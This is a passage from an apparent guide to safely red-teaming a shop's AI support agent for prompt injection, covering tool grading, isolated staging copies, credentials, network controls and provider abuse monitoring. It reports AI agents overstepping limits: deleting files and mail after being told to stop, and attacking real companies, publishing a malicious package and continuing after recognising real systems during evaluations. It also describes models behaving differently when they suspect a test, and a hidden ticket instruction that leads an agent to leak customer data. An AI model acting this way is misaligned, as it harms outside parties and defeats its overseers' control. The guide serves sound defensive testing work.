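A list of what an agent can do should include more than the tool definitions sent to the model. The testers on Mondaq often find that an agent can do more than its product team intended, because someone added a convenience, such as file inspection, that turned into a general way to run commands. The shop should therefore also list the credential behind each tool, everything that credential permits, and any other credential the agent could find. Such a list would have shown that the token at PocketOS could be used to delete databases.

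A tool may run live, with its real code acting on the shop's real systems, if it exposes no private data and the shop can reverse any change itself. A tool whose effects reach real customers or outside companies needs a test account, such as the payment company's test mode or a mailbox the testers own. The shop should use a stub if no test account would contain the effect, or if nobody is sure what the tool can reach.

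Suppose the support agent turns out to have nine tools, several more than its managers had in mind:

| Tool | Can the shop undo it? | How far does it reach? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the public help pages | Nothing to undo | Public text | Run live |
| Look up an order | No record changes, but the shop cannot recall data that someone has read | Customers, the provider's logs, the test logs | Test account: invented customers only |
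| Add a note to a ticket | Yes, if staff find every note | Support staff and later sessions | Test account: the testers' own tickets, cleared after each run |
| Save a note to memory | Yes, but not what later sessions did because of it | Every later customer | Test account: a separate memory, wiped after each run |
| Issue a refund | Only with outside help | Customer, payment company, accounts | Test account: the payment company's test mode |
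| Send an email | No | Anyone with a mailbox | Test account: two mailboxes the testers own, with a block on all others |
| Change a delivery address | Only until the parcel leaves | Customer and courier | Stub |
| Schedule a follow-up | Only until it runs | Whatever the follow-up does, perhaps after the test has ended | Stub |
| Delete a customer's record | Only from a backup that the agent cannot reach | Every system that uses the record | Stub |

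The order lookup is one of the riskier tools on the list when the customers are real, because every successful probe copies their details into the logs. Engineers might well mark it as safe anyway, since it only reads data. The data leak in the late-parcel ticket uses both the order lookup and the email tool, so the shop should grade each tool on the assumption that the agent will combine it with all the others.

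The tester loses little evidence by using a stub in these cases. If the stub records the tool's name and the values in the call, the harness can still detect that the agent tried to delete customer 31's record. For the tools on test accounts, the testers can find the same evidence in their mailboxes and the payment company's test records.

As with the rules of engagement, the shop has to enforce these decisions in software or through the credentials, because PocketOS and Replit's customer both relied on instructions.

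Test accounts limit damage, but an agent that behaves well on one may still cause damage elsewhere. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports in *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* that Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried an OpenClaw assistant on a test mailbox, where it worked properly. When she moved it to her main mailbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop. An agent working on a test copy can also reach the original files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that was clearing out a test copy when it followed folder links into the live files and deleted 48,218 of them. That account is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

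The second column should say "yes" only after someone has carried out the undo. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both nominally had backups, but had to wait for an outside company to find a usable one. Grigorev now has a program that restores the previous night's backup to a new database every day and queries it to check that it works. For the shop, an hour's rehearsal before the test would be enough. Someone would create a ticket note, a memory entry and a test refund, then reverse all three, and a second person would confirm that nothing remains.

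## Building a staging copy and checking that it is isolated

Once the shop has graded the support agent's tools, it can build the staging copy, where most of the probing will happen. The copy has to resemble the production system closely enough that an attack that works on the copy would probably work on the real agent, but it also has to be cut off from everything the real agent can affect. These aims conflict at almost every step, because any part the shop replaces for safety is no longer tested.

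### Copying the agent and inventing its customers

The build starts with the text and settings that shape the agent's behaviour, including the instructions the shop sends with every request, the exact model version, the tool definitions, the help pages the agent can search and any notes it has saved to memory. The model chooses a tool partly by its name and description, so renaming the refund tool "refund_staging" changes the agent under test and hints to it that the refund isn't real.

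The staging agent's permissions should match the production agent's. If the production agent's database login can read every table, the staging login should be able to read every table in the staging database. An engineer who notices excessive permissions while building the copy should tighten them in production first and then copy the result, because tightening only the staging permissions would mean testing a safer agent than the one that answers customers.

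The data should be invented from scratch. Masking, which replaces names and numbers in real records, tends to miss details that customers typed into their tickets, such as a neighbour's name or a door code. Fifty invented customers are enough for the late-parcel ticket if their records are consistent, with an order for every refund and a past delivery date for every late parcel. However, invented tickets are tidier than real ones. Real customers paste in whole email threads and switch languages halfway through, and a test without such tickets will miss any weakness that depends on them. Support staff can make the test data more realistic by writing some tickets from memory.

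Invented details can also belong to somebody. Email addresses should end in a domain the shop owns or in a reserved ending, such as .test or .example, that internet standards prevent anyone from registering. A reserved ending is safer, but the agent may recognise it as fake. It also helps to give each invented customer a marker, a unique string of characters, in a field that a leak would include. The harness can then search outgoing mail for the markers, and the shop can search places that staging data should never reach.

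### Separate credentials

A credential works for whoever presents it. If the payment company receives a refund request with the shop's live key, it issues the refund, whether the request came from the real support desk or a test server. It therefore treats two environments that share the key as one system. PocketOS lost its database this way.

Every service the copy uses therefore needs a separate staging credential that production rejects. Engineers usually remember the keys for payments, mail and the database, but they are more likely to forget the secret that signs login sessions. If both environments use the same secret, production may accept a session that began in staging. If a copied settings file still contains the address to which the payment company reports completed refunds, a test refund may be recorded as genuine in the real accounts. The key for the model provider should also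 be separate, so that the shop can cancel it without stopping the support desk, although a second key on the same account may not protect production from a suspension.

Separate credentials barely reduce realism as long as they carry the same powers over staging that the originals have over production. They should still be ones whose leak would do the shop little harm. An agent may read a key in a settings file or a careless error message, and the shop's application then sends that text to the model with the next request. From there the key can end up in places the shop never chose.

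In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), chief research officer at the security company Dragos, describes a test of where such text goes. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique decoy. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the decoys included web links, hostnames, passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud. No legitimate system had reason to use them, so when someone used one, the team knew that its prompt had leaked.

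Moore found evidence of intruders at at least three companies that host models. According to Cornelißen, none of the three had noticed until Dragos told them, and the earliest intrusion dated from mid-July. In the largest case, thieves took a couple of hundred cloud keys, tried some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Prompts also leaked without any break-in, because resellers on a marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts using the marketplace's ordinary logging features.

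Zero data retention gave less protection than its name suggests. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that people opened test links days after the team sent them, even though that setting was on. In one documented case, somebody in China opened a link 24 days later.

The prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models with a single key, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*. OpenRouter said that nobody had broken into its own systems. In November it removed three hosting companies, Together AI, Phala and Novita, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. Together AI said that a coding agent had exposed a credential, which let an outsider download stored prompts. Phala reported a compromised server. Novita said that for more than five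 months a routing mistake had sent some requests to the model's developer instead of to Novita's own machines. Since Novita did not describe an intruder, these may not be the three companies where Moore found intruders.

These admissions make it hard to dismiss the findings as a security company's marketing. The findings are weaker evidence about a shop that sends its requests straight to the company that makes its model, because fewer businesses handle the text on the way. As Techno-Science notes, the test does not show that every AI provider discloses its customers' prompts. Still, keeping working production secrets out of the staging copy takes the shop little effort, and it means the copy cannot leak one, whichever companies carry its traffic.

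### Stand-ins for the tools and the model

Each tool that cannot run live needs a replacement, and the replacements differ in what they hide from the tester:

| Replacement | How it works | What the test no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | Fixed code returns a plausible answer and changes nothing | Flaws in the real tool, and any answer the engineer did not foresee |
| Model-simulated tool | A second language model reads each call and makes up an answer | The real tool's limits; answers may also vary between runs or contradict each other |
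| Vendor's test account | The outside company processes the call with practice data | Fraud checks, limits and delays that apply only to live accounts |
| Local model in place of the hosted one | The whole agent runs on the shop's own machines | Whether the production agent would resist the attack |

Stubs are the safest choice, but a crude one can distort the results. If the stub for changing a delivery address always reports success but stores nothing, an agent that looks the order up again will find the old address and may repeat the change several times, which would look like a fault in the agent. The stub should therefore store the changes it reports until the end of the run. It should also reject whatever the real tool rejects. If the real tool rejects refunds larger than the order's value, a stub that accepts any amount will exaggerate the damage an attacker could do.

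A model-simulated tool saves the work of writing all this out and can respond to unexpected calls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes using this method for some of the company's safety research, with a second model answering every tool call. The method suits a first search for weaknesses, when the tester doesn't yet know which tools an attack will use. It is a poor basis for an attack success rate, because a refund may fail in one run and go through in the next for reasons unrelated to the agent. It also adds charges for the second model.

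Test accounts are better for refunds and email because they run much of the vendor's real code, but the shop should find out what the test mode leaves out. If the live payment service would hold a suspicious refund for review and the test mode pays it immediately, the tester should record that an attack that succeeded in testing might have faced this review in production.

An agent may also behave differently if its surroundings look artificial. When Anthropic rebuilt part of a real incident as a simulation, two of its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from this, since the environment was in fact simulated. Similarly, if a shop's agent hands out refunds in an obviously fake setting, the result could overstate the danger. An agent could also behave well because it has recognised a test. What the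 agent wrote during the run will sometimes show that it suspected a test, but an agent that doesn't mention one may still have recognised it.

Replacing the hosted model with a local one removes the most realism. It keeps the probes away from the provider, avoids the usual charges and lets the shop disconnect the copy from the internet completely. But the shop would then be testing a different agent, so a success rate measured on a local model is almost no evidence about the agent in production. The shop can still use a local model to rehearse, checking that the harness records tool calls and that the stubs and the reset work, and then switch to the hosted model for the actual tests.

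### Closing the network

The staging environment should block all outgoing traffic, called egress, by default. In August, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, listed precautions that include restricting egress, monitoring agents and keeping cloud credentials out of their reach. Similarly, when OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex internet access, Willison reported at the time that the feature was off by default and that OpenAI advised users to allow only the domains and methods they needed.

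The support agent's copy needs three network openings: to the model provider, the payment company's test mode and the mail service. The mail opening is the hardest to control, because a rule that lets the copy reach the mail company's servers also lets it email anyone. The shop can put a small mail program in between that forwards messages to the testers' two mailboxes and logs and discards the rest.

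A successful probe may also expose the model provider's key if the key is on the machine where the agent's tools run. The shop can instead keep the key on a separate relay, which adds it to each request from staging and passes the request on to the provider. The agent can then use the model without access to the key.

Some providers offer tools, such as web search, that run on the provider's own machines. The shop's egress rules do not apply to these tools because their traffic starts at the provider. Unless a scenario needs them, the shop should turn them off in the request and note the difference from production. The shop should also have a separate rule for domain name lookups, which can carry a little data out even when every other connection is closed.

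Blocking outbound traffic stops any attack that ends with the agent sending data to an outside address from finishing. A harness that waits for the data to arrive would then score the attack as a failure. The harness should count the blocked attempt as evidence that the attack worked, so it needs the firewall's log as well as the agent's.

### Anthropic's evaluations that reached real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that test environments it believed to be sealed had been connected to the internet. The environments, built by an outside company called Irregular, hosted capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the production systems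 of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says its review of evaluation runs began on Thursday, July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday, July 27, and published its account on July 30. By then it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest incident dated from April.

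The set-up had two faults in every case. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had a live internet connection that neither company had noticed. The prompt also wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, but did not limit where it could look for the flag. A model that reached a real system therefore had reason to think the system was part of the exercise, and had no instruction to leave it alone.

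In the most serious incident, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it. Across these runs, it obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

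In the second incident, a document in the exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour until PyPI's security systems removed it. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

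In the third, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 real targets for an alternative. It broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity. The shop therefore can't count on outsiders to report that its staging copy is leaking. It can't rely on occasional spot checks either. Anthropic says it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

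The July review also missed an incident. It relied on a search by an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

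Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now describes two faults in the models, which read the evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

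Some of the support for this comes from re-running the models from points in the original transcripts. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that had originally stopped on its own continued the attack in most of the re-runs, which makes its original stop less reassuring.

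The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the episode as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner built all four environments. That is fair, but the article leaves out that Anthropic was responsible for the misleading prompt and checked too few transcripts. Anthropic also found misconfigured sandboxes (isolated computing environments) in its internal evaluations. Models had made use of the misconfigurations, though without harming outside systems. A shop that hires a testing team divides the work in the same way, so it should name one person who has to prove that the environment is isolated.

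Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, and METR's investigation is the main outside check on it. Their agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no barrier failed. With that access, safety depended on whether the model kept to authorised actions and on how quickly someone could notice and stop it if it didn't.

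### The rules that followed, and what a shop can use

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them with a set of practices for every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards. By default, evaluations should run in a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model, with the keys kept outside it. The evaluator should verify this setup before every evaluation. Exceptions for internet access depend on whether Anthropic and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope.

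Before the runs begin, the model under test should look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to get out. It should be told to stop and report if it succeeds, and people should supervise it closely. The evaluator should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents that get stuck often look for another way to finish the task. Every prompt must state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, unlike the statement "You do not have internet access", which would then be false. During the run, a monitor that has been given the scope must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alert a person to any violation and end the exercise.

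These practices do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, and the shop's test carries less risk than the 2026 evaluations. Those evaluations measured what a model could do when told to break into something, so the evaluators had removed the safeguards that block cyberattacks. The runs in the four incidents also lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A support agent handles a ticket in a few steps, and nobody at the shop has asked it to attack anything. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked it.

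That reassurance may apply to less of the shop's test than it seems to. The hidden instruction in the late-parcel ticket is to issue a refund and send an email. These are ordinary tasks for a support agent, so a filter that looks for malware is unlikely to stop either one. Like the exercise prompt in Anthropic's tests, the instruction also gives the agent a harmful goal.

A shop can make much the same set-up mistakes, such as assuming that a connection is closed, inventing a company that turns out to exist, or leaving the logs unread. A broken stub that leaves the agent stuck is also a safety problem, since the PocketOS agent began searching for another credential after a mismatch in staging. The shop should first run a legitimate ticket through every tool to check that each one works.

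However, the shop should be careful about copying the rule about prompts. An evaluator writes the prompt for a capability test, but the agent's instructions are part of what the shop is testing. Adding a line that forbids contact with outsiders could prevent the failure the tester is looking for. The shop has to enforce the boundary through network rules and credentials, which don't change the agent's behaviour until it tries to cross the boundary.

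### Checking from the inside, watching and resetting

An engineer should test the isolation from the machine where the agent's tools run, using the same account that they use. A check from a laptop in the office proves very little, because the laptop has different permissions and a different route to the network. Each check in the following table has a result that the shop can write down in advance:

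| Check from inside staging | Result if isolation works |
|---|---|
| Open a public website, by name and by numeric address | Both attempts fail |
| Connect to the production database and order system | No connection |
| Search files and settings for credentials, and try any that turn up on a harmless production request | Production rejects all of them |
| Ask the cloud host's internal service for a credential | No answer, or a credential that works only in staging |
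| Send an email to a third mailbox that the testers own | The mail program discards it |
| Issue a test refund | It appears in the payment company's test records and nowhere in the live ones |
| Send a harmless request to the model | It succeeds |
| Read the firewall and mail logs | Every blocked attempt above is there |

The check on the cloud host covers the route that Brandel took into one company's customer data. The request to the model tests whether the machine still has a network connection, because without one every attempt to get out would fail and the isolation would look perfect. The last check shows whether anyone could detect a real escape.

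The engineer can then run a separate session in which the agent has the same tools and is told to look for any way out of the staging copy, stop at the first one that works and report it. People tend to test the routes they thought of when they wrote the rules, and an agent may try others. This may take an hour for a support agent with a few narrow tools, but an agent that can run commands should get much longer. The shop should repeat the quick checks before every test session, because a single changed setting can reopen a route.

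During the runs, someone with the power to stop the test has to watch the logs. The agent's actions should trigger the alerts. In Anthropic's later experiments, monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Its new monitors, which check actions during a run and can block them, caught the behaviour reliably. The shop can use simple rules, such as an alert for any blocked connection, unlisted email recipient or use of a production credential from a staging address. It should also search the production systems for the markers in its invented records. If customer 31's marker turns up in the real order database, staging is not isolated and the test has to stop.

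Between runs, the shop should delete the staging machine and build a new one from a saved image, which also removes any background scripts an agent left behind. The image should include the database, the agent's memory and an empty list of scheduled tasks. Outside companies hold the mailboxes and test refunds, so the rebuild doesn't reset them. The harness has to empty the mailboxes and use a new order for each run. Comparing the rebuilt database with the saved one takes seconds and shows whether the reset worked.

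Frequent resets hide attacks that build up over time. A ticket on Monday might plant a note in the agent's memory that affects a different customer's ticket on Thursday, and a reset on Tuesday would wipe the note before it did any harm. A test run for this kind of attack should include both tickets and whatever happens between them, with the reset only at the end.

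## How model providers detect and restrict test traffic

Even an otherwise isolated staging copy sends every probe to the model provider, which runs automated and human checks for forbidden use and restricts customers who seem to break its rules. These checks build on one another, so a tester who knows their usual order can tell a one-off block from the early stages of a suspension.

### From a blocked request to a closed account

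The fastest checks deal with one request at a time. The model may refuse a request because its developer trained it to, or the request may be stopped by a classifier, a program that sorts text by kind and severity of harm. OpenAI may also delay an answer that would normally appear word by word, showing it only after further checks have passed. The shop would first notice that the model seemed slow.

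Signals from single requests then add up across the account. Microsoft's 2025 guidance describes a score that rises with the volume and severity of harmful content, and with conduct that looks intentional, such as "recurring jailbreak attempts". A tester who follows good practice and runs each scenario 25 times deliberately produces that kind of repetition.

Providers usually involve human reviewers late, if at all. By default, Microsoft uses automated tools, including AI models, to review a sample of the suspicious traffic, and adds human reviewers where necessary. These reviewers are Microsoft employees who need a manager's approval and retrieve individual requests by number.

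The provider can then warn the customer, block more requests or send them to a weaker model. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's early 2026 guide for its coding agent Codex, OpenAI routed high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2 when monitors detected signs of suspicious cyber activity. The request logs recorded which model had answered, and affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

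Providers normally warn customers before suspending them, but they can skip the warning. Microsoft typically gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem "except in cases of severe or recurring abuse". A suspended customer can usually appeal. OpenAI takes appeals through a link in its deactivation email or an online form, and asks for the user and organisation IDs and any relevant context. The shop's context would be the signed approval and the test dates, which it should have ready before the first probe.

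### The accounts a test exposes

When a harness uses a language model to write its attacks, the test exposes two accounts to abuse detection. The shop's account carries the finished ticket, with the malicious instruction placed among the shop's own instructions, its tool definitions and a complaint about a parcel. The attack writer's account carries a request to invent messages that trick a support agent into giving away customers' details. This request is probably more likely to be refused or flagged because it states its purpose openly, although the providers' documentation gives no figures to confirm this. If another model scores the transcripts, every attack also passes through that model's account.

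If a hired team owns the attack writer's account, suspending that account stops the test but leaves the support desk running. The team should not use the shop's key for this work, because any flags would then count against the organisation that serves customers. OpenAI also lists inappropriate sharing of keys among its grounds for deactivating an account.

### OpenAI's three monitoring systems

OpenAI describes three systems that watch requests through its API, the interface that software such as the shop's uses to reach a model:

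| System | What it looks for | What the shop would see | What the shop could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety checks | Breaches of OpenAI's policies, with biology and chemistry named as current triggers | An error and a warning email | The organisation's access to the model, or one end user's access |
| Cybersecurity checks | Suspicious cyber activity on models with a high cyber rating | The error code *cyber_policy* | The organisation's access to those models, or one end user's access |
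| Misalignment monitoring | An agent that may have misread its instructions while doing something consequential | The error code *misalignment_policy_violation*, and an alert if the shop has set one up | The conversation |

OpenAI introduced the general checks with GPT-5 and still describes them in terms of that model. The checks sort requests by risk level. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends the warning email. If those requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

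The cybersecurity checks also have a seven-day period, which seems to be how long the restriction lasts, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back "before the 7-day period ends". The checks apply to any API model that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's guide names two specialised models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, but other models can have these ratings too, so the shop needs to look up the rating of the model it uses.

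OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for a whole organisation if its traffic exceeds thresholds that OpenAI does not publish. If the organisation sends a different safety identifier for each end user, OpenAI may instead restrict only the affected user, after human review and warnings.

When the general checks find a clear violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier completely. OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock identifiers, so a tester should never send probes under a real customer's identifier.

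OpenAI's cybersecurity checks also apply to organisations with zero data retention. OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for these customers, and an error may arrive partway through a streamed answer. It can still limit one identifier or the whole organisation if suspicious activity reaches its thresholds.

Misalignment monitoring concerns the agent's conduct more than the customer's. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misinterpreted its instructions. It concentrates on cases such as access to sensitive data, transfers of that data and destructive changes. If the late-parcel ticket succeeds and the agent emails ten customers' details to a stranger, that comes close to the cases the system looks for. The monitor might still miss it, because the shop's application may pass the ticket to the model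 as the user's own message, which could make the malicious instruction look like something the user wanted.

The review runs alongside the agent, so the refund may have gone through before the system stops the conversation. The shop generally can't resume a stopped conversation through the API. Automatic stopping also depends on how the application preserves the conversation between requests, and the system doesn't cover OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes the monitoring for its Astra models. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI can't explain in detail what it detected.

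OpenAI says a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, so a stop of this kind doesn't mean the provider has found the customer at fault. The shop can have alerts sent to its own server, and during a test they should go to the engineer on duty.

### Anthropic's cyber safeguards and verification tiers

Anthropic also checks for cyber misuse as requests arrive. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026 edition) says anyone can use the generally available models to review code, look for flaws in their own source code and sort security alerts. Classifiers may interrupt other security work, such as analysing malware or checking that an exploit (a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw) works.

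Organisations and individuals whose legitimate work runs into these blocks can apply for verified access. The provider checks who they are and what they do, then relaxes some safeguards for them. The arrangement resembles the advance registration in the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, except that applicants do not need a link to a university. The later edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

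| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

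The shop could probably qualify for Defense Access, but Red Team Access would be harder to get. An in-house team must show that its company has an established security programme, for example through a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of its skills. A company that relies on outside testers should have the testing firm apply instead. The firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw.

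Approval for a firm's own systems doesn't cover work for clients. The firm must apply again for that, usually to provide a "managed service" in which its staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A hired team that plans to write attacks with Claude needs both approvals, and the shop should ask to see them.

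Customers must normally let Anthropic retain data to enrol. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form listed organisations with zero data retention as ineligible. Anthropic now admits them for internal work if they already have a retention exemption for its Claude Fable or Mythos models.

A tester may also have to change the harness. Defense Access accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and after December 15, 2026 it will not accept API keys at all. In Anthropic's developer console, Red Team Access already requires customers to turn off API keys and sign in another way. The customer must also turn the programme on for a workspace (a separate area within its account) other than the default one. If a Red Team customer adds more users than its tier allows, every workspace loses the relaxed safeguards until the number is back within the limit.

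### What verified access does not cover

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. OpenAI accepts individuals into Blue but not Red, and buying a larger contract doesn't guarantee either tier. Approved access doesn't take effect until an administrator turns it on. A Blue customer who chooses GPT-6.2 Sol still gets the standard safeguards, because OpenAI relaxes them on that model only for Red customers.

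Neither company currently allows the shop to use verified access for its live support agent. OpenAI excludes customer-facing traffic from Daybreak, and Anthropic tells customers to keep such traffic in a workspace without the programme unless Anthropic has approved the product. Relaxing the safeguards only on the staging copy would give it weaker protection than the live agent it is meant to represent. For the shop's test, verified access belongs on the account used to write the attacks.

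Anthropic relaxes only its cyber safeguards, so it still applies its usual blocks to scenarios about dangerous biology. It also prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier. A probe that keeps an agent working until the operator's money runs out may come close to violating that ban, so the shop should ask before running one.

OpenAI warns that requests may still be refused, rerouted or returned with a *cyber_policy* error after a customer is approved. When this happens, it advises customers to check first that they used the right organisation, project and model. Approval does not include zero data retention or permission to test someone else's system. OpenAI also says it does not configure the customer's tools, test environment or scope, so the rules of engagement and egress rules matter as much after approval as before.

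### Google, Microsoft and Amazon as hosts

A shop that reaches its model through a cloud company has a different set of monitors to consider. The main rules for models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the three largest hosts are:

| Host | Data kept for abuse checks | Who reviews it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Prompts and answers selected for human review | Automated review first, then Microsoft staff | A chance to explain in most cases, then suspension |
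| Google Cloud's agent platform, for models it labels "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's | Logs of prompts and answers | Automated tools, then Google staff | A request for clarification, then suspension |
| AWS Bedrock | For most OpenAI models, flagged traffic; for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, all traffic; up to 30 days in both cases | Automated tools, and possibly AWS staff for flagged Fable traffic | An email enquiry, then suspension |

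A suspension by Google could be the broadest, because the company may end a customer's access to the agent platform or to "Google Cloud services", which for some shops would include the website and the order database. Google also warns that customers may be unable to opt out of logging for some Advanced AI features. For its separate Gemini API, which gives developers access to Google's own models, Google keeps prompts, context and answers for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

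AWS emails questions to the address on the account and may suspend customers who do not reply, according to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. At a small company, that address may belong to whoever opened the account years ago, so the questions may go unread.

Microsoft lets some customers apply for modified abuse monitoring, which turns off human review and the storage of prompts. Automated review may continue, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit access or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

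The hosts also differ in what they let model developers see. Microsoft says prompts are not available to OpenAI, and AWS says it does not share retained text with model developers. On Google's platform, developers may run their own investigative tools on the logs, and a customer who wants Anthropic's verified access must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

The rules change quickly. An edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* from earlier in 2026 described automated checks with no human review. The shop should save a dated copy of the rules that apply to its account when it signs the test agreement.

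### Whether prompt-injection tests trigger these systems

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers red-team their applications and check whether someone can redirect them through prompt injection. AWS's *Prompt injection security* recommends regular testing for the same weakness, including penetration testing. Neither document exempts the resulting traffic from abuse detection.

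Microsoft comes closest to naming such tests as a trigger, because it counts recurring jailbreak attempts towards its abuse score. But a jailbreak comes from the user, and Microsoft does not say in its description of the score whether instructions hidden in a document count in the same way.

The late-parcel ticket is a poor match for the triggers that OpenAI and Anthropic name, because refunds and emails are ordinary work for a support agent. OpenAI's misalignment monitor is more likely to block the test, and it would stop the conversation without closing the account.

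On this evidence, a prompt-injection test could plausibly trigger some of the checks, but the providers do not document that this commonly happens or that it leads to suspension. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers had had their accounts suspended for studying a model's behaviour, but those cases predate the current rules.

The risk also depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do. If the support agent could run commands, a scenario might have it download a malicious program or search for credentials. That would be exploit work delivered by prompt injection, and the cyber safeguards look for such activity. The shop should hold back these scenarios until the provider has answered.

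### Evidence on false alarms

The best figures on wrongly blocked security work are for refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports on 2,390 interactions from a US student competition in which teams defended live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, and 12.2% were refused outright. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening, 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for reading logs.

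Vocabulary seemed to matter more than purpose. A model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Saying that the work was authorised did not help. When the researchers removed such statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell does not explain why the rate for already refused prompts started at only 21.8%, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, the result fits the providers' practice of verifying an organisation through its account rather than through a claim in a prompt, which anyone can type.

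The study measured whether a model helped, not whether a provider flagged or suspended anyone, and a student asking how to remove an intruder is doing different work from a tester sending tickets to a support agent. The 12.2% is therefore probably a poor estimate of the shop's risk of losing its account. It is a better estimate of how often a model might refuse to write attacks, though models may refuse those requests more often than requests for help with defence.

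The providers acknowledge that their checks make mistakes but give no error rates. OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect only a small portion of traffic. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI acknowledged in September that the extra checks on Astra would sometimes interrupt harmless work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user can review the flagged action, but a task run through the API stops.

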